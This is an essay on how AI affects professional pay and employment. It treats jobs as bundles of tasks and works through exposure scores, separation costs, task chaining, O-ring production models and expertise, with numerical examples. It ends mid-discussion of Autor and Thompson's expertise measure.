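# What Professional Pay Is For When AI Does the Visible Part of the Job

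## Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation describe a job as a bundle of tasks. A task is one activity, such as reading a scan or drafting a contract. A job is the set of tasks that an employer hires one worker to do, and an occupation, such as pharmacist, translator or tax accountant, is a group of jobs that share a name and roughly the same tasks. The tasks in a job form a bundle because the worker sells them together for one price. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do many single tasks cheaply and well, including some that outsiders most associate with the professions. But professionals are paid for the whole job, so AI's effect on their pay depends on what employers and clients were paying for.

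Most customers see a pharmacist take a prescription and hand back a labelled box of medicine. Dispensing is the pharmacist's visible task, the one by which outsiders know the occupation. The pharmacist also checks the dose against the patient's other medicines, phones the doctor about a prescription that looks wrong, explains how to take the tablets, supervises the assistants, and is accountable if the wrong box goes out. Everything in the job besides the visible task makes up the remaining duties. A machine that picks and labels boxes takes over much of the dispensing but very little of the remaining duties. Customers have been paying for those duties too, even if they have never thought about them, and their receipts don't show what share of the price covers them.

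An employer pays one wage for all the tasks in a job, so most of those tasks have no market price of their own. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) write in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that "labor markets price jobs, not tasks." A pharmacist, for example, earns the same for an hour on the telephone as for an hour at the counter. Exceptions include translators who charge by the word and solicitors who charge a fixed fee for a will, though even these fees usually cover more than the activity they name.

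In a competitive market, a wage tends to follow the marginal value of work, which is what one more unit is worth to a buyer, rather than the value of the whole supply. A town with no pharmacists would be in serious trouble, but a pharmacy chain that already employs eight considers only what a ninth would add. Autor's (2026) lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, put the test for labour as a question about staying at home for the day: "Would we be missed?" Pay can also include rent, meaning pay above what would keep the worker in the occupation, for example because a licence limits entry. Bundling can be another source of rent. In the theory of Edmond and Mongey (2019), in *Unbundling Labor*, workers whose talents come as a package can earn rents, and competition removes those rents once technology makes the talents separable and the workers easier to replace.

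### Why employers bundle tasks

A firm could in principle hire a different person for every task. Sherwin Rosen's 1978 article *Substitution and Division of Labour* gave an early formal account of how firms divide tasks among workers according to comparative advantage. Becker and Murphy's *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1994, first published in 1992) instead starts with identical workers, who come to differ because they specialise. A surgeon who operates every day becomes better at it than a doctor who operates occasionally, and has more reason to study surgery.

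In their model, making a product requires a continuous range of tasks, all of them necessary. A team of $n$ workers splits the range equally, so each takes a share of $1/n$. Output per worker, $B(H,n)$, rises with general knowledge $H$ and with team size, because narrower shares allow more practice. But the cost of coordination per worker, $C(n)$, rises with team size too: people shirk, misunderstand each other, or hold out for a larger cut. Net output per worker is

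$$y = B(H,n) - C(n)$$

and the best team size is the one at which one more specialist adds exactly as much to coordination costs as to output. Without coordination costs, only the size of the market would limit how narrow jobs could get (which was Adam Smith's view). More knowledge raises the gain from specialising. Becker and Murphy point to American doctors, of whom probably no more than 15 per cent were specialists in the nineteenth century and over 75 per cent by the time they wrote.

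Their example of the opposing pull is the paediatrician. A doctor who saw only one childhood disease would know more about it, but parents often do not know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several such doctors to find out. So most paediatricians stay general, and narrower specialists appear for conditions such as cancer and liver disease, which take a great deal of knowledge to diagnose and treat.

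*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same trade-off with a small numerical example. A firm needs three tasks done in order. They require skill worth 3, 1 and 2 per unit of time, and they take 1, 2 and 2 units of time. A worker's wage rate is the sum of the skills the job requires, and the firm pays that rate whichever task the worker is doing. Handing work to someone else takes 3 units of time after the first task and half a unit after the second.

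| How the firm divides the work | Cost if hand-offs take no time | Cost with hand-off time |
|---|---|---|
| Three workers, one task each | 9 | 18.5 |
| One worker for tasks 1 and 2, another for task 3 | 16 | 18 |
| One worker for task 1, another for tasks 2 and 3 | 15 | 24 |
| One worker for all three | 30 | 30 |

When hand-offs are free, the firm does much better with narrow jobs. When hand-offs take time, it does slightly better by merging the first two tasks into one job. The worker in that job earns 4 per unit of time, even while doing task 2, which would pay 1 as a separate job. Dividing this worker's wage according to the hours spent on each task would therefore overprice task 2 by a factor of four.

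Another reason for bundling, besides hand-offs, is that doing one task can make a worker better at a related one, according to Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026). If programmers find faults faster in code they wrote themselves, that would help explain why "coder" and "debugger" are not separate jobs. A programmer who leaves the coding to AI would then lose some speed at debugging.

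Economists call tasks complements when each is worth more if the other is done well. Imas gives the examples of a cook who follows most of the steps in a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* In jobs like these, one task can be a bottleneck, meaning that its quality limits the value of the whole result.

Machines change the trade-off, because a worker can hand a task to a machine without having to coordinate with another colleague. *Automation Enables Specialization* tests this idea on supermarket cashiers, whose job combines scanning goods with taking payment. Cashiers who scanned faster took longer over payments, which suggests that effort on one task came at the expense of the other. The field experiment supported the prediction that workers put more effort into their remaining tasks when a machine takes over part of the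 job. Occupations vary a good deal in how easily an employer can remove a task, and Garicano and colleagues call a bundle weak when its tasks are easy to separate and strong when they are hard to separate.

### How exposure scores are built

The best-known figures on AI and work leave most of this out. They come from exposure scores, which measure how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) produced the most widely used set in *GPTs are GPTs*. They used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that then listed 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. For each task, they asked whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could cut the time a person needs by at least half with no loss of quality.

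A task got the label E1 if the model alone could do this, E2 if it would take additional software built on the model, and E0 otherwise. Human annotators and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, each labelled the tasks. An occupation's main score is a weighted average of its tasks, with E1 counted as one, E2 as a half and E0 as zero. Tasks that O\*NET lists as core carry twice the weight of supplemental ones. On this measure, about 80 per cent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent in occupations with at least half exposed.

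The second figure depends heavily on how much credit is given to software that did not yet exist. The human labels put 3 per cent of workers above the halfway mark based only on what the models could do unaided, and up to 49 per cent with all the potential software fully counted. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged this and other weaknesses. They called the 50 per cent threshold somewhat arbitrary, and noted that barbers had reasonably high exposure because the scores ignored how much each task matters to the occupation. They also wrote that if jobs do not really break down into tasks, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated". Their definition of exposure did not distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that displaces one.

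Those scores are out of date, because they describe the models of early 2023. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Exposure Scores* that policy studies still rely on them. They also report that when Yin and colleagues had ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 apply the original rubric, mean exposure differed 3.6-fold between models. The models disagreed most about supervisory roles and about occupations that mix mental with physical work. Newer indices are also sensitive to how tasks are weighted. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), the number of workers in highly exposed occupations falls from 30.1 to 26.2 million if every task gets full weight, instead of giving less weight to tasks that models rate as exposed but that show no AI penetration.

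The scores still have some value. Lund and colleagues cite work by Dominski and Lee, who updated exposure as AI improved and found that a ten-point higher score was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. That association is sizeable, but a comparison by Frank and colleagues, also in Lund's survey, found that different exposure scores correlated only weakly with one another (sometimes negatively) and that no single score predicted unemployment risk well. Exposure scores therefore seem to help identify the occupations where something may happen, but to be much less useful for predicting what will happen there. *AI and jobs*, a review of the field by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), finds no agreement on whether a high score means that the occupation might vanish, that it might change, or that its workers might need retraining. The measures take the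 existing work process as given and do not include wages, prices or costs of adoption.

### A ten-task job with nine tasks exposed

Suppose a job has ten equally weighted tasks and AI can speed up nine of them. On the main measure used by Eloundou and colleagues, the job scores 90 per cent if a chatbot is enough for all nine tasks, but 45 per cent if they all need additional software.

The exposure score counts tasks, not hours, so neither number is a share of the working week. If a job has ten tasks that each take four hours of a 40-hour week, and AI exactly halves the time for nine of them, the same workload takes 22 hours. If the tenth task takes 22 hours and the others two hours each, the same workload takes 31 hours with AI. The exposure score is identical in both cases.

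Even the right number of hours would not give the number of jobs, which also depends on how much more buyers want when the price falls. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price drops by one per cent. If, in the 22-hour case, the price falls in line with labour time and the AI costs next to nothing, then with an elasticity of 1 buyers take 82 per cent more and total hours stay the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, total hours fall by about 26 per cent, and with an elasticity of 2 they rise by 82 per cent. The same technology and exposure score can therefore accompany either layoffs or a hiring boom.

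Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in May 2026 that when 90 per cent of a job is automated, everyone does the other 10 per cent. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* treats this as one of several possible outcomes. If AI does the nine tasks completely in the example with equal tasks, four hours of human work yield what used to take forty, so workers who kept the same hours and pace would need customers for ten times the output. They might instead spend longer on the tenth task and do it better, which raises their pay only if buyers value the improvement. Otherwise the firm needs fewer of them.

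Pay depends on which tasks are left as much as on how many. If a pharmacist's one remaining task is judging whether two drugs are safe together, only people with the training can do the job, and their pay may rise. If it is handing over the bag, many more people qualify and pay is likely to fall. Autor contrasts ride-hailing, where technology removed the expertise and left the labour, with accounting, where it removed supporting tasks and left the expertise. He concludes that exposure alone is not enough to predict the outcome in either.

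How much of a job AI does also depends on the order of the tasks. A lecturer preparing a lecture does the research, slides and examples one after another, so they can delegate the whole block to AI and check it once. A tutor does similar tasks between questions to a student, and would have to stop and check the AI's work each time. Demirer and colleagues found this pattern in US data. Among occupations with the same share of exposed steps, AI carried out fewer of those steps when they were scattered through the workflow.

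A long period of stable employment can also be misleading. Imas points out that a firm gains most from automating a task when it is the last one that still needs a person, because that saves the whole wage. Automating one task out of twenty still leaves the firm paying someone to do the other nineteen. By that reasoning, our ten-task worker might be safe, and even better paid, while the tenth task resists automation, then lose the job quickly once that task can be automated. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose work is largely one task, than about management consultants, who score far higher on exposure.

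Pay is even harder to forecast than employment, because employers can combine the tasks AI doesn't do with tasks from other jobs, or split them among specialists. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans criticizes most estimates of AI's effect on wages for holding the old bundle of tasks fixed, since a skill that had no effect on the old wage can largely determine the new one. For example, a pharmacist who is good with anxious patients may have earned nothing extra for it when the job was mostly dispensing, but employers could hire for that skill if the job becomes mainly advising patients.

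## When one task can be separated from a job

A pharmacy can leave dispensing to a machine and employ people only to advise patients, if splitting the work doesn't cost too much. The separation cost is what a firm loses by taking one task out of a job, including through handovers, lost context and confusion over who is responsible. A job is a weak bundle of tasks when this cost is low and a strong bundle when it is high. Garicano and colleagues argue that AI's effect on an occupation depends on this cost as well as on which tasks AI can perform.

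### The two-task model

In their model, a job consists of two tasks, and AI can be used in either of two ways. It can assist with one task, improving the work while the same worker still does both tasks and sells the complete service. Or it can do that task on its own, while a human does only the other. Splitting the job saves more human time, but the firm has to bear the separation cost.

AI has to be more capable to do a task alone than to help with it. In a July 2026 talk, summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano calls the level of ability needed to work alone the autonomy threshold. He compares AI below the threshold to cruise control and AI above it to autonomous driving. The threshold rises as work gets messier. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* gives examples of clean, easily checked work where AI is already crossing it, such as writing a function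 for a well-specified program or drafting a routine contract clause.

Suppose a worker earns $50 an hour and handles cases that each take five hours on task A and three on task B. AI costs $5 per case, and when used as an assistant, it halves the time on task A.

| Arrangement | Human hours per case | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Worker without AI | 8 | $400 |
| Worker with an AI assistant | 5.5 | $280 |
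| AI does task A, a human does task B | 3 | $155 plus the separation cost |

Splitting the job pays only if the separation cost is below $125. That is the price of the 2.5 hours that the assisted worker still spends on task A. More generally, if AI costs the same in both arrangements, splitting pays when

$$s < w\,h_A$$

where $s$ is the separation cost, $w$ the hourly wage, and $h_A$ the hours that an assisted worker still spends on task A.

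Both arrangements reduce the human time in each case, so the effect on employment again depends on the elasticity of demand. Let the separation cost be $25, for half an hour that the human doing task B spends going over the AI's work. The split job then costs $180 and takes 3.5 hours. If prices follow costs, a firm that used to sell 100 cases, with 800 hours of work in them, will need these hours instead:

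| Elasticity of demand | Hours with an AI assistant | Hours if the firm splits the job |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 657 | 522 |
| 1 | 786 | 778 |
| 2 | 1,122 | 1,728 |

Splitting the job removes more work than assistance does when demand is inelastic, meaning that customers buy little more as the price falls. If demand is elastic, the lower price of the split job attracts so many extra customers that it employs more people. Garicano and colleagues find that the standard effect, in which AI substitutes for labour, occurs in weak bundles only when demand is inelastic enough, so a weak bundle is not enough by itself to predict job losses. This condition appears in the May 2026 version of their paper but not in Garicano's March summary (Garicano 2026).

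The table holds the wage at $50, but splitting a job can also change the wage. If only task A required years of training, the firm might find people to do task B alone for $30 an hour. The split job would then cost $95 plus the separation cost, so splitting would save money as long as the separation cost stayed below $185. Firms therefore have the strongest reason to split a job when many people can do the leftover work, which is also when splitting lowers pay the most. In his talk, Garicano called what remains in such cases the shell of a job, which more people can fill, and said that workers' rents collapse. On this view, as Markus' Academy puts it, the real threat to workers is unbundling rather than automation.

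Workers in a strong bundle also keep more of the revenue. If clients kept paying $400 per case, workers would receive $275 of it (69 per cent) in the assisted job but only $175 (44 per cent) in the split one. Competition can erode that advantage because everyone else in the occupation can get the same assistant. Coy retells Garicano's story of a graduate student who said that AI would let her finish a doctorate in ten days instead of four years. Garicano pointed out that others could do the same, so a thesis of that quality was no longer worth as much.

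### What makes a bundle strong

Garicano argues in *The task is not the job* that unpredictable demand is one thing that keeps tasks together in a job. A customer service firm could send routine calls to AI and the rest to people if it knew in advance which were routine, but a call about a simple bug may turn up a much harder problem with the customer's account.

Suppose a human agent costs $4 per call, AI costs $0.50, and transferring a call from AI to a human adds $6, because the customer has to explain everything again and may lose patience. If one call in five needs a human, starting every call with AI costs $2.50 on average, and the firm saves money. If half the calls need one, the average rises to $5.50, and the firm does better to have people answer every call. If the firm could tell in advance which half needed a human, the average would be only $2.25, so most of the $5.50 comes from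 not knowing which calls will be hard.

Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu spent time at a leading customer service firm in Hangzhou, China, which had spent two years using an AI model built for its field. The firm still relied on human agents to recognise what customers were not saying outright, and to avoid the kind of exchange that ends up on social media. A senior manager said that leaving only the routine work to AI would mean "frequent switches between the AI and human modes", and that the coordination would cost too much. The case fits the theory well, but it rests on one manager's judgement. Garicano gives no figures for the cost of a switch, or for how many agents the firm employed before and after adopting the model.

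Production spillovers also strengthen a bundle. In Garicano's example, radiologists are better at interpreting a scan if they have already spoken to the patient and gone through the medical record. In the $50-an-hour job, if someone who had not done task A needed an extra hour for task B, the separation cost would rise by $50. An extra two and a half hours would remove the whole gain from splitting.

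Spillovers between tasks can also be negative, as they were for the supermarket cashiers in *Automation Enables Specialization*. The experiment rotated cashiers between their usual job and one in which they only scanned goods. They scanned over 10 per cent faster in the narrower job, and neither practice nor a different mix of customers explained the gain. The faster scanning therefore offsets part of a supermarket's cost of separating scanning from payment.

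The remaining trait is that some contributions cannot be measured separately, a problem Garicano takes from the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz. If a firm gets task A from an AI supplier and task B from a person, and the result is bad, it needs to know which of them to correct, replace or stop paying. If one worker does both, the firm can judge the result alone. Garicano connects this with legal responsibility, since banks, regulators and clients want someone to blame. But a firm could know exactly which party made a mistake and still have nobody it could sue.

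These traits are plausible, but they don't yet let us sort occupations in advance. Garicano acknowledged in his talk that we lack good research on which bundles will survive. Without an independent measure of the separation cost, we could end up calling a bundle weak just because its tasks have already been separated, which would make the theory true by definition.

### Travel agents, accountants and bookkeeping clerks

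Garicano's main example of a weak bundle is the travel agent. Online booking let travellers search for flights, compare hotel rates and buy tickets themselves. Employment of travel agents is now more than 60 per cent below its dot-com peak, according to Ernie Tedeschi of Stripe Economics, whom Garicano cites. But average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025. The agents who stayed moved upmarket, charged planning fees, and joined luxury consortia that offer upgrades and personalised itineraries. Garicano interprets this as online booking replacing the weak part of the job and leaving agents with the strong part.

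The rise in average earnings doesn't prove that the agents who stayed are better paid. A reader of Silicon Continent, the newsletter that carried Garicano's article, objected that the average would also rise if the lowest-paid agents had left, and the figures are consistent with this. If six of ten agents earn 79 per cent of the private-sector average and the other four earn 99 per cent, their mean is 87 per cent. If the six leave and nothing else changes, the mean rises to 99 per cent. Telling this apart from a real gain would require following the same agents over time. The earnings figures are also weekly and cover everyone who works at a travel agency, so they don't establish Garicano's further claim that surviving agents earn more per hour.

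The fall in employment is better evidence that booking was easy to separate, although those decades also included a pandemic that stopped most travel. It also suggests that "weak" and "strong" may describe particular purchases better than whole occupations. A traveller can easily book a return flight to Madrid without an agent, but may still want one to plan a three-week honeymoon in four countries and rearrange it when a ferry stops running.

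Accountants are Garicano's example of a strong bundle. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of automation for accountants and auditors at 94 per cent. Citing the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Garicano says that the country now has 1.6 million accountants and auditors, with median pay of $81,680, and that the bureau expects their number to grow by 5 per cent through 2034, faster than the average for all jobs. It expects the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks to fall by 6 per cent over the same decade. Garicano attributes the difference to the tasks in each job. Clerks record transactions and reconcile ledgers, which software can do separately, while accountants apply tax law to a particular client and sign audits that banks and regulators rely on.

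This comparison supports the theory only modestly. The growth figures are the bureau's projections rather than measurements of what AI has done. The two occupations also differ in training and legal standing, and either difference could protect accountants even if their tasks were easy to separate. Garicano doesn't give employment in 2013, which would have been a useful baseline for the current 1.6 million.

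Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both spent much of their time on routine work, such as spotting discrepancies, compiling tables and doing arithmetic, until computers took it over. Wages then rose for accounting clerks and fell for inventory clerks, according to research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson that Harford (2025) describes in *Whose job is safe from AI?* Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Expertise* that the outcome depends on whether removing tasks raises or lowers the expertise that the remaining ones require. An accounting clerk without the routine bookkeeping might spend the day on exceptions and clients' problems, as Gans suggests. Fewer people would qualify for that work, so pay could rise while employment fell. A weak bundle can therefore mean fewer jobs without lower pay for those who keep them.

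### When firms redraw the boundaries

In the two-task model, both tasks start in the same job, and the question is whether AI will separate them. Gans models why they were in the same job at all. He ranks tasks by the expertise they require and assumes that a job's wage reflects the task that requires the most. Giving an expert an easy task wastes expensive time, but giving it to someone else forces that person to reconstruct what the expert already knows. In a competitive market, the boundaries between jobs settle where these costs balance.

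In a hypothetical law firm, a senior lawyer costs $100 an hour, a junior costs $40, and a routine document takes two hours to prepare. The document costs $200 if the senior lawyer prepares it. The junior would need four extra hours to get to know the case, bringing the cost to $240, so the senior lawyer keeps the task. If a good AI summary of the case cuts those four hours to one, the junior's version costs $120 and the task moves to the junior. AI has then changed both jobs without doing any of the work that either lawyer does for the client, so a measure of which tasks AI can perform would not capture the change.

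Gans finds that automation can either narrow a job or widen it. A machine with standardised interfaces, meaning that its inputs and outputs come in a fixed form that anyone can use, tends to split the job it enters. If running the machine takes knowledge that the worker already has, a job in the middle of the ranking tends to grow, as long as the number of different jobs stays the same. In an example Gans gives elsewhere, a hospital where AI reads scans could combine consulting with physicians and overseeing the AI in one broad job, or hire a specialist for each.

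Small changes in technology can also move a lot of work between occupations while saving firms very little. When a firm is already close to its cheapest division of labour, slightly shifting the boundary between jobs barely affects its costs. Someone looking only at cost savings could therefore miss the change. Large, sudden reorganisations come instead from standardised interfaces, or from jobs appearing or disappearing. Gans finds that splitting and recombining jobs can bias estimates of AI's effect on wages in opposite directions.

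Of his results, the one about junior workers is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that bundling protects jobs. A strong bundle can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. Suppose a $5 AI tool at the law firm prepares the document with half an hour of supervision. The senior lawyer, who already knows the case, can supervise it for a total of $55. Using the junior would cost $65, because the junior would still need an hour to read the summary first. The firm therefore gives the task back to the senior lawyer, and if the junior's job consisted mainly of such documents, the firm no longer needs a junior.

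Losing the junior role can cut off the supply of future seniors, since juniors often do menial work in exchange for training. Garicano and Luis Rayo compare what a trained graduate using AI is worth with what AI produces alone. In their model, if the first is more than $e$ (about 2.72) times the second, apprenticeships are guaranteed to be at least as profitable as they were before AI. Below that level, training gets shorter because the master has less saleable knowledge to pass on, and further advances in AI could make apprenticeships collapse. So a firm that wants trained lawyers in ten years may still not find it profitable to train them.

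### Runs of adjacent tasks

A model with only two tasks cannot show how the surrounding tasks affect how hard it is to separate one task from a job. Demirer and colleagues model work as a sequence of steps. A human can do a step by hand, do it with AI and check the output, or leave it entirely to AI. In their example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI can fetch, analyse and draft in a single run, which they call a chain, and the data scientist checks only the draft. An AI step with human work before and after it always needs its own check, so AI can do a step unsupervised only inside a chain.

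Suppose that any check takes an hour, that AI gets each step right nine times in ten, and that it starts again whenever its output fails the check. If AI only drafts the report, checking takes 67 minutes on average. If it also does the analysis and the two steps are checked together, the chance that both succeed is 81 per cent and the average rises to 74 minutes. A data scientist who could do the analysis by hand in 20 minutes would be the better choice if that step stood alone, because checking AI's analysis separately would take 67 minutes. But when AI is already drafting the report, giving it the analysis too adds only about seven minutes of checking, so the firm saves about 13 minutes of human time.

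The same arithmetic explains why AI can improve for a long time without much visible effect. The data scientist would keep doing the analysis if AI got it right less than about 77 per cent of the time, so an improvement from 60 to 75 per cent would change nothing. Once AI's accuracy rose a little above 77 per cent, the whole step would move to AI at once.

To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of what AI could do with data from Anthropic's Economic Index on what people actually have AI do. O\*NET does not record the order of tasks, so they had a language model put each occupation's tasks in sequence. They also used a catalogue of business processes whose order practitioners had documented. In both datasets, the steps AI performed came in unbroken runs far more often than chance would produce. AI was also more likely to perform a given kind of step in workflows where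 it performed the neighbouring steps. Comparing similar steps across workflows helps rule out differences between the steps as the explanation, but people in some fields may use more AI for everything, which would produce a similar pattern.

In a job like tutoring, the tasks that AI could do are scattered, so a firm would find it expensive to separate any one of them. That makes tutoring a strong bundle in the two-task model. But an earlier version of the paper by Demirer and colleagues suggests that AI may enter tutoring as a complete AI tutor, once it is good enough to chain all the activities. A high separation cost protects the tutor from losing a single task but not from a system that does the whole job, because the firm would not need to separate any tasks to use it.

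### Whether better agents lower the separation cost

AI agents, which carry out many steps of work on their own, could weaken some bundles. An agent that can solve the difficult account problem doesn't need to transfer the call, so unpredictable demand should matter less as agents improve. Spillovers may also weaken where an agent can record what it learned and pass it on, though a doctor's impression of a patient is probably harder to pass on than a case file. Better agents seem to affect responsibility least, since it depends largely on courts and licensing.

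Programmers were early users of agents, so software is a good place to look for evidence. A news report on the work of Garicano and colleagues, *AI threatens jobs that can be ‘unbundled’* (2026), singled out software engineers as people who should worry. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, including changes to code and calendar entries. They estimated the effects of AI tools from differences in when firms adopted them. Coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment. With agents, code review became a bottleneck because reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision.

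Review is much of the separation cost in this case, since someone has to understand code they didn't write and fit it into the rest of the product. The agents made coding less work and review more work. The finding is also some evidence against the assumption in Demirer and colleagues' model that checking a chain takes the same effort however long the chain is. The bottleneck could shrink later if agents write better code or review it reliably.

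Jobs would not necessarily become narrower even if coordination costs clearly fell. Demirer and colleagues point out that easier hand-offs help divide work among more people, but AI also reduces the skill needed for the remaining tasks, which makes it easier for one person to do several of them. They leave the net effect open. Direct evidence on how AI changes the mix of tasks within real projects is still limited, according to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026).

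Better agents also tend to be better assistants, which reduces what a firm gains from splitting a job. In the $50-an-hour example, the firm splits the job at a separation cost of $100. If AI improves until an assisted worker spends only half an hour on task A, and the separation cost falls to $30, the firm keeps the job together because splitting it would save only $25 of human time. The assisted worker then spends 3.5 hours on each case, compared with eight before AI. The strong bundle keeps a human doing both tasks, but the firm needs fewer workers. At an elasticity of 0.5, total hours fall by about 35 per cent, the same as in the earlier example where the firm split the job at a separation cost of $25.

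## How the remaining duties gain or lose value

Whether a firm splits a job or keeps it together, people still do whatever AI does not, and their pay depends on what that work is now worth. At an Anthropic press briefing in New York on 5 May 2026, Amodei spoke optimistically about automating 90 per cent of a job. He said the remaining 10 per cent "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he was recalling arguments by Imas and by Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo.

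A worker could gain at most tenfold this way, because that figure assumes the automated part takes no human time. Amodei also mentioned Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. If checking AI's part takes a tenth of the time that doing it used to take, each case needs 19 per cent of the old hours (10 per cent for the remaining duties and 9 per cent for checking), and the gain is about 5.3-fold.

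Higher productivity doesn't guarantee higher pay, or even the same number of jobs. Amodei's reason for hope was the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper steam power. But he added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause a big disruption. According to *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he argued in June that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. The last 10 per cent can pay more only if buyers want more of the result or a better one, and the people producing it are hard to replace.

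### Why a remaining task can become worth more

The economist Michael Kremer named his 1993 O-ring model of production after the faulty rubber seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, the qualities of the steps multiply, so one bad step spoils the result however good the others are. If each step in a ten-step process succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the whole process works about 90 per cent of the time, but at 95 per cent per step that falls to about 60 per cent.

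When every step of a process must succeed, automating some steps can make the human part more valuable without changing it. If machines do nine of the ten steps with 95 per cent reliability each, all nine succeed 63 per cent of the time, so raising human reliability on the tenth by one percentage point raises the chance of overall success by 0.63 points. If the machines improve to 99 per cent, the same human improvement adds 0.91 points. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes a 2015 passage in which Autor uses Kremer's model to make this argument about automation.

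Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a limit on the worker's time. Their worker divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks in a job, and the quality of each task depends on the time it gets. When a machine takes over a task, it delivers a fixed quality, and the worker spreads the freed time over the tasks that are left. As Imas sets out the model, the quality of a task is proportional to the time spent on it. With $n$ tasks, $h$ hours, productivity $a$ per hour and $k$ tasks done by machines of quality $\theta$, output is

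$$Y_k = \theta^k\left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

as long as at least one task still needs a person. Suppose that a job has three tasks, that the worker has one unit of time, and that quality simply equals time spent. A machine can do any of the tasks with quality 1/3, the same as the worker originally managed.

| Tasks done by machines | Human time on each remaining task | Output | Compared with no machines |
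|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/27 | 1 |
| One | 1/2 | 1/12 | 2.25 times |
| Two | 1 | 1/9 | 3 times |
| All three | None | 1/27 | 1 |

Output triples because the worker can give the third task three times as much attention, even though the machines do the other two no better than the worker did. Automating the third task as well would eliminate the gain.

This makes each task harder to automate than the one before. The first machine raises output if its quality is above 4/27, less than half the worker's original quality. The second needs a quality above 1/4, because by then the worker is spending half the day on each remaining task. The third needs a quality above 1, three times the worker's original quality, because the worker now spends the whole day on that task. A firm might still accept worse output to save the wage, and that possibility matters a good deal for pay.

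Suppose the original output in this example sells for $100 a day, revenue rises in proportion to output, and each machine costs $20 a day. Before AI, the firm could pay the worker up to $100 a day. With two machines, it takes in $300, spends $40 on the machines, and could pay the worker up to $260. The worker has no new skills, and buyers need not value the third task more than they did before. The firm can pay more because the machines do the other two tasks well enough to free the worker's time for the third.

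Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to adopt several machines at once. If each machine has a quality of 1/2 and costs $250 a day, renting one raises revenue to $337.50 but leaves the firm with $87.50 before wages, less than the $100 it had without any. Renting two raises revenue to $675 and leaves $175, so the firm rents two or none. A small fall in the daily cost of each machine, from $290 to $285, would therefore take the worker from doing three tasks to doing one.

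The assumption that quality grows in proportion to time is generous. A lawyer with three times as long to plan a strategy will not usually produce one three times as good. If quality instead grows with the square root of time, two machines that match the worker's original quality raise output by 73 per cent rather than 200. If extra time doesn't improve quality, output stays the same and the worker has two-thirds of the day free. The firm could then give the worker more cases, as in Amodei's version, or employ fewer people.

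Spillovers between tasks can also delay the gain. In the *Workflows and Automation* model, automating the first few tasks in a closely related group adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay productive at the tasks machines cannot do. Automating the rest of the group adds more. Gans and Goldfarb's central point still holds under these changes to the assumptions. Exposure scores treat tasks as independent, so they overstate how many workers AI displaces when the tasks are complements.

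### Easy tasks, hard tasks and who can do the job

The O-ring example has only one worker, so it leaves out competition for the improved job. Autor and Thompson (2024) start from that competition. Their lecture, *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise*, compares crossing guards, whose median pay in the United States was $36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earned $137,380. People's lives depend on both jobs, but controllers are scarcer because very few people can direct aircraft, while most adults could learn to stop cars outside a school.

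In the model in *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), workers can do every task up to their own level of expertise and none above it. A worker must be able to do all the tasks in a job that machines do not, so the hardest remaining task sets the entry requirement. If a machine takes over that task, less expert people can do the rest, and their arrival pushes pay down. If the machine takes over easier tasks, hard ones make up more of the job. This "winnows out less expert workers" and makes the expertise of those who remain more valuable.

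Lecture slides from MIT (2026) give the example of an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks. If the lost tasks are the expert ones, employment rises and wages stay level or fall. Losing the inexpert tasks instead raises wages, while employment stays level or falls. Productivity rises in both cases, so a worker who loses the expert part of a job doesn't necessarily take a pay cut.

To test the theory, Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions for 303 US occupations from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost and gained. They then matched these changes to wages and employment in 1980 and 2018. They measured the expertise of a task by the vocabulary of its description. A description scores higher if it contains words that are rare in ordinary writing and appear mostly in one field, such as plumbing or ornithology. Occupations with higher scores paid more,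 which suggests that the measure does reflect expertise.

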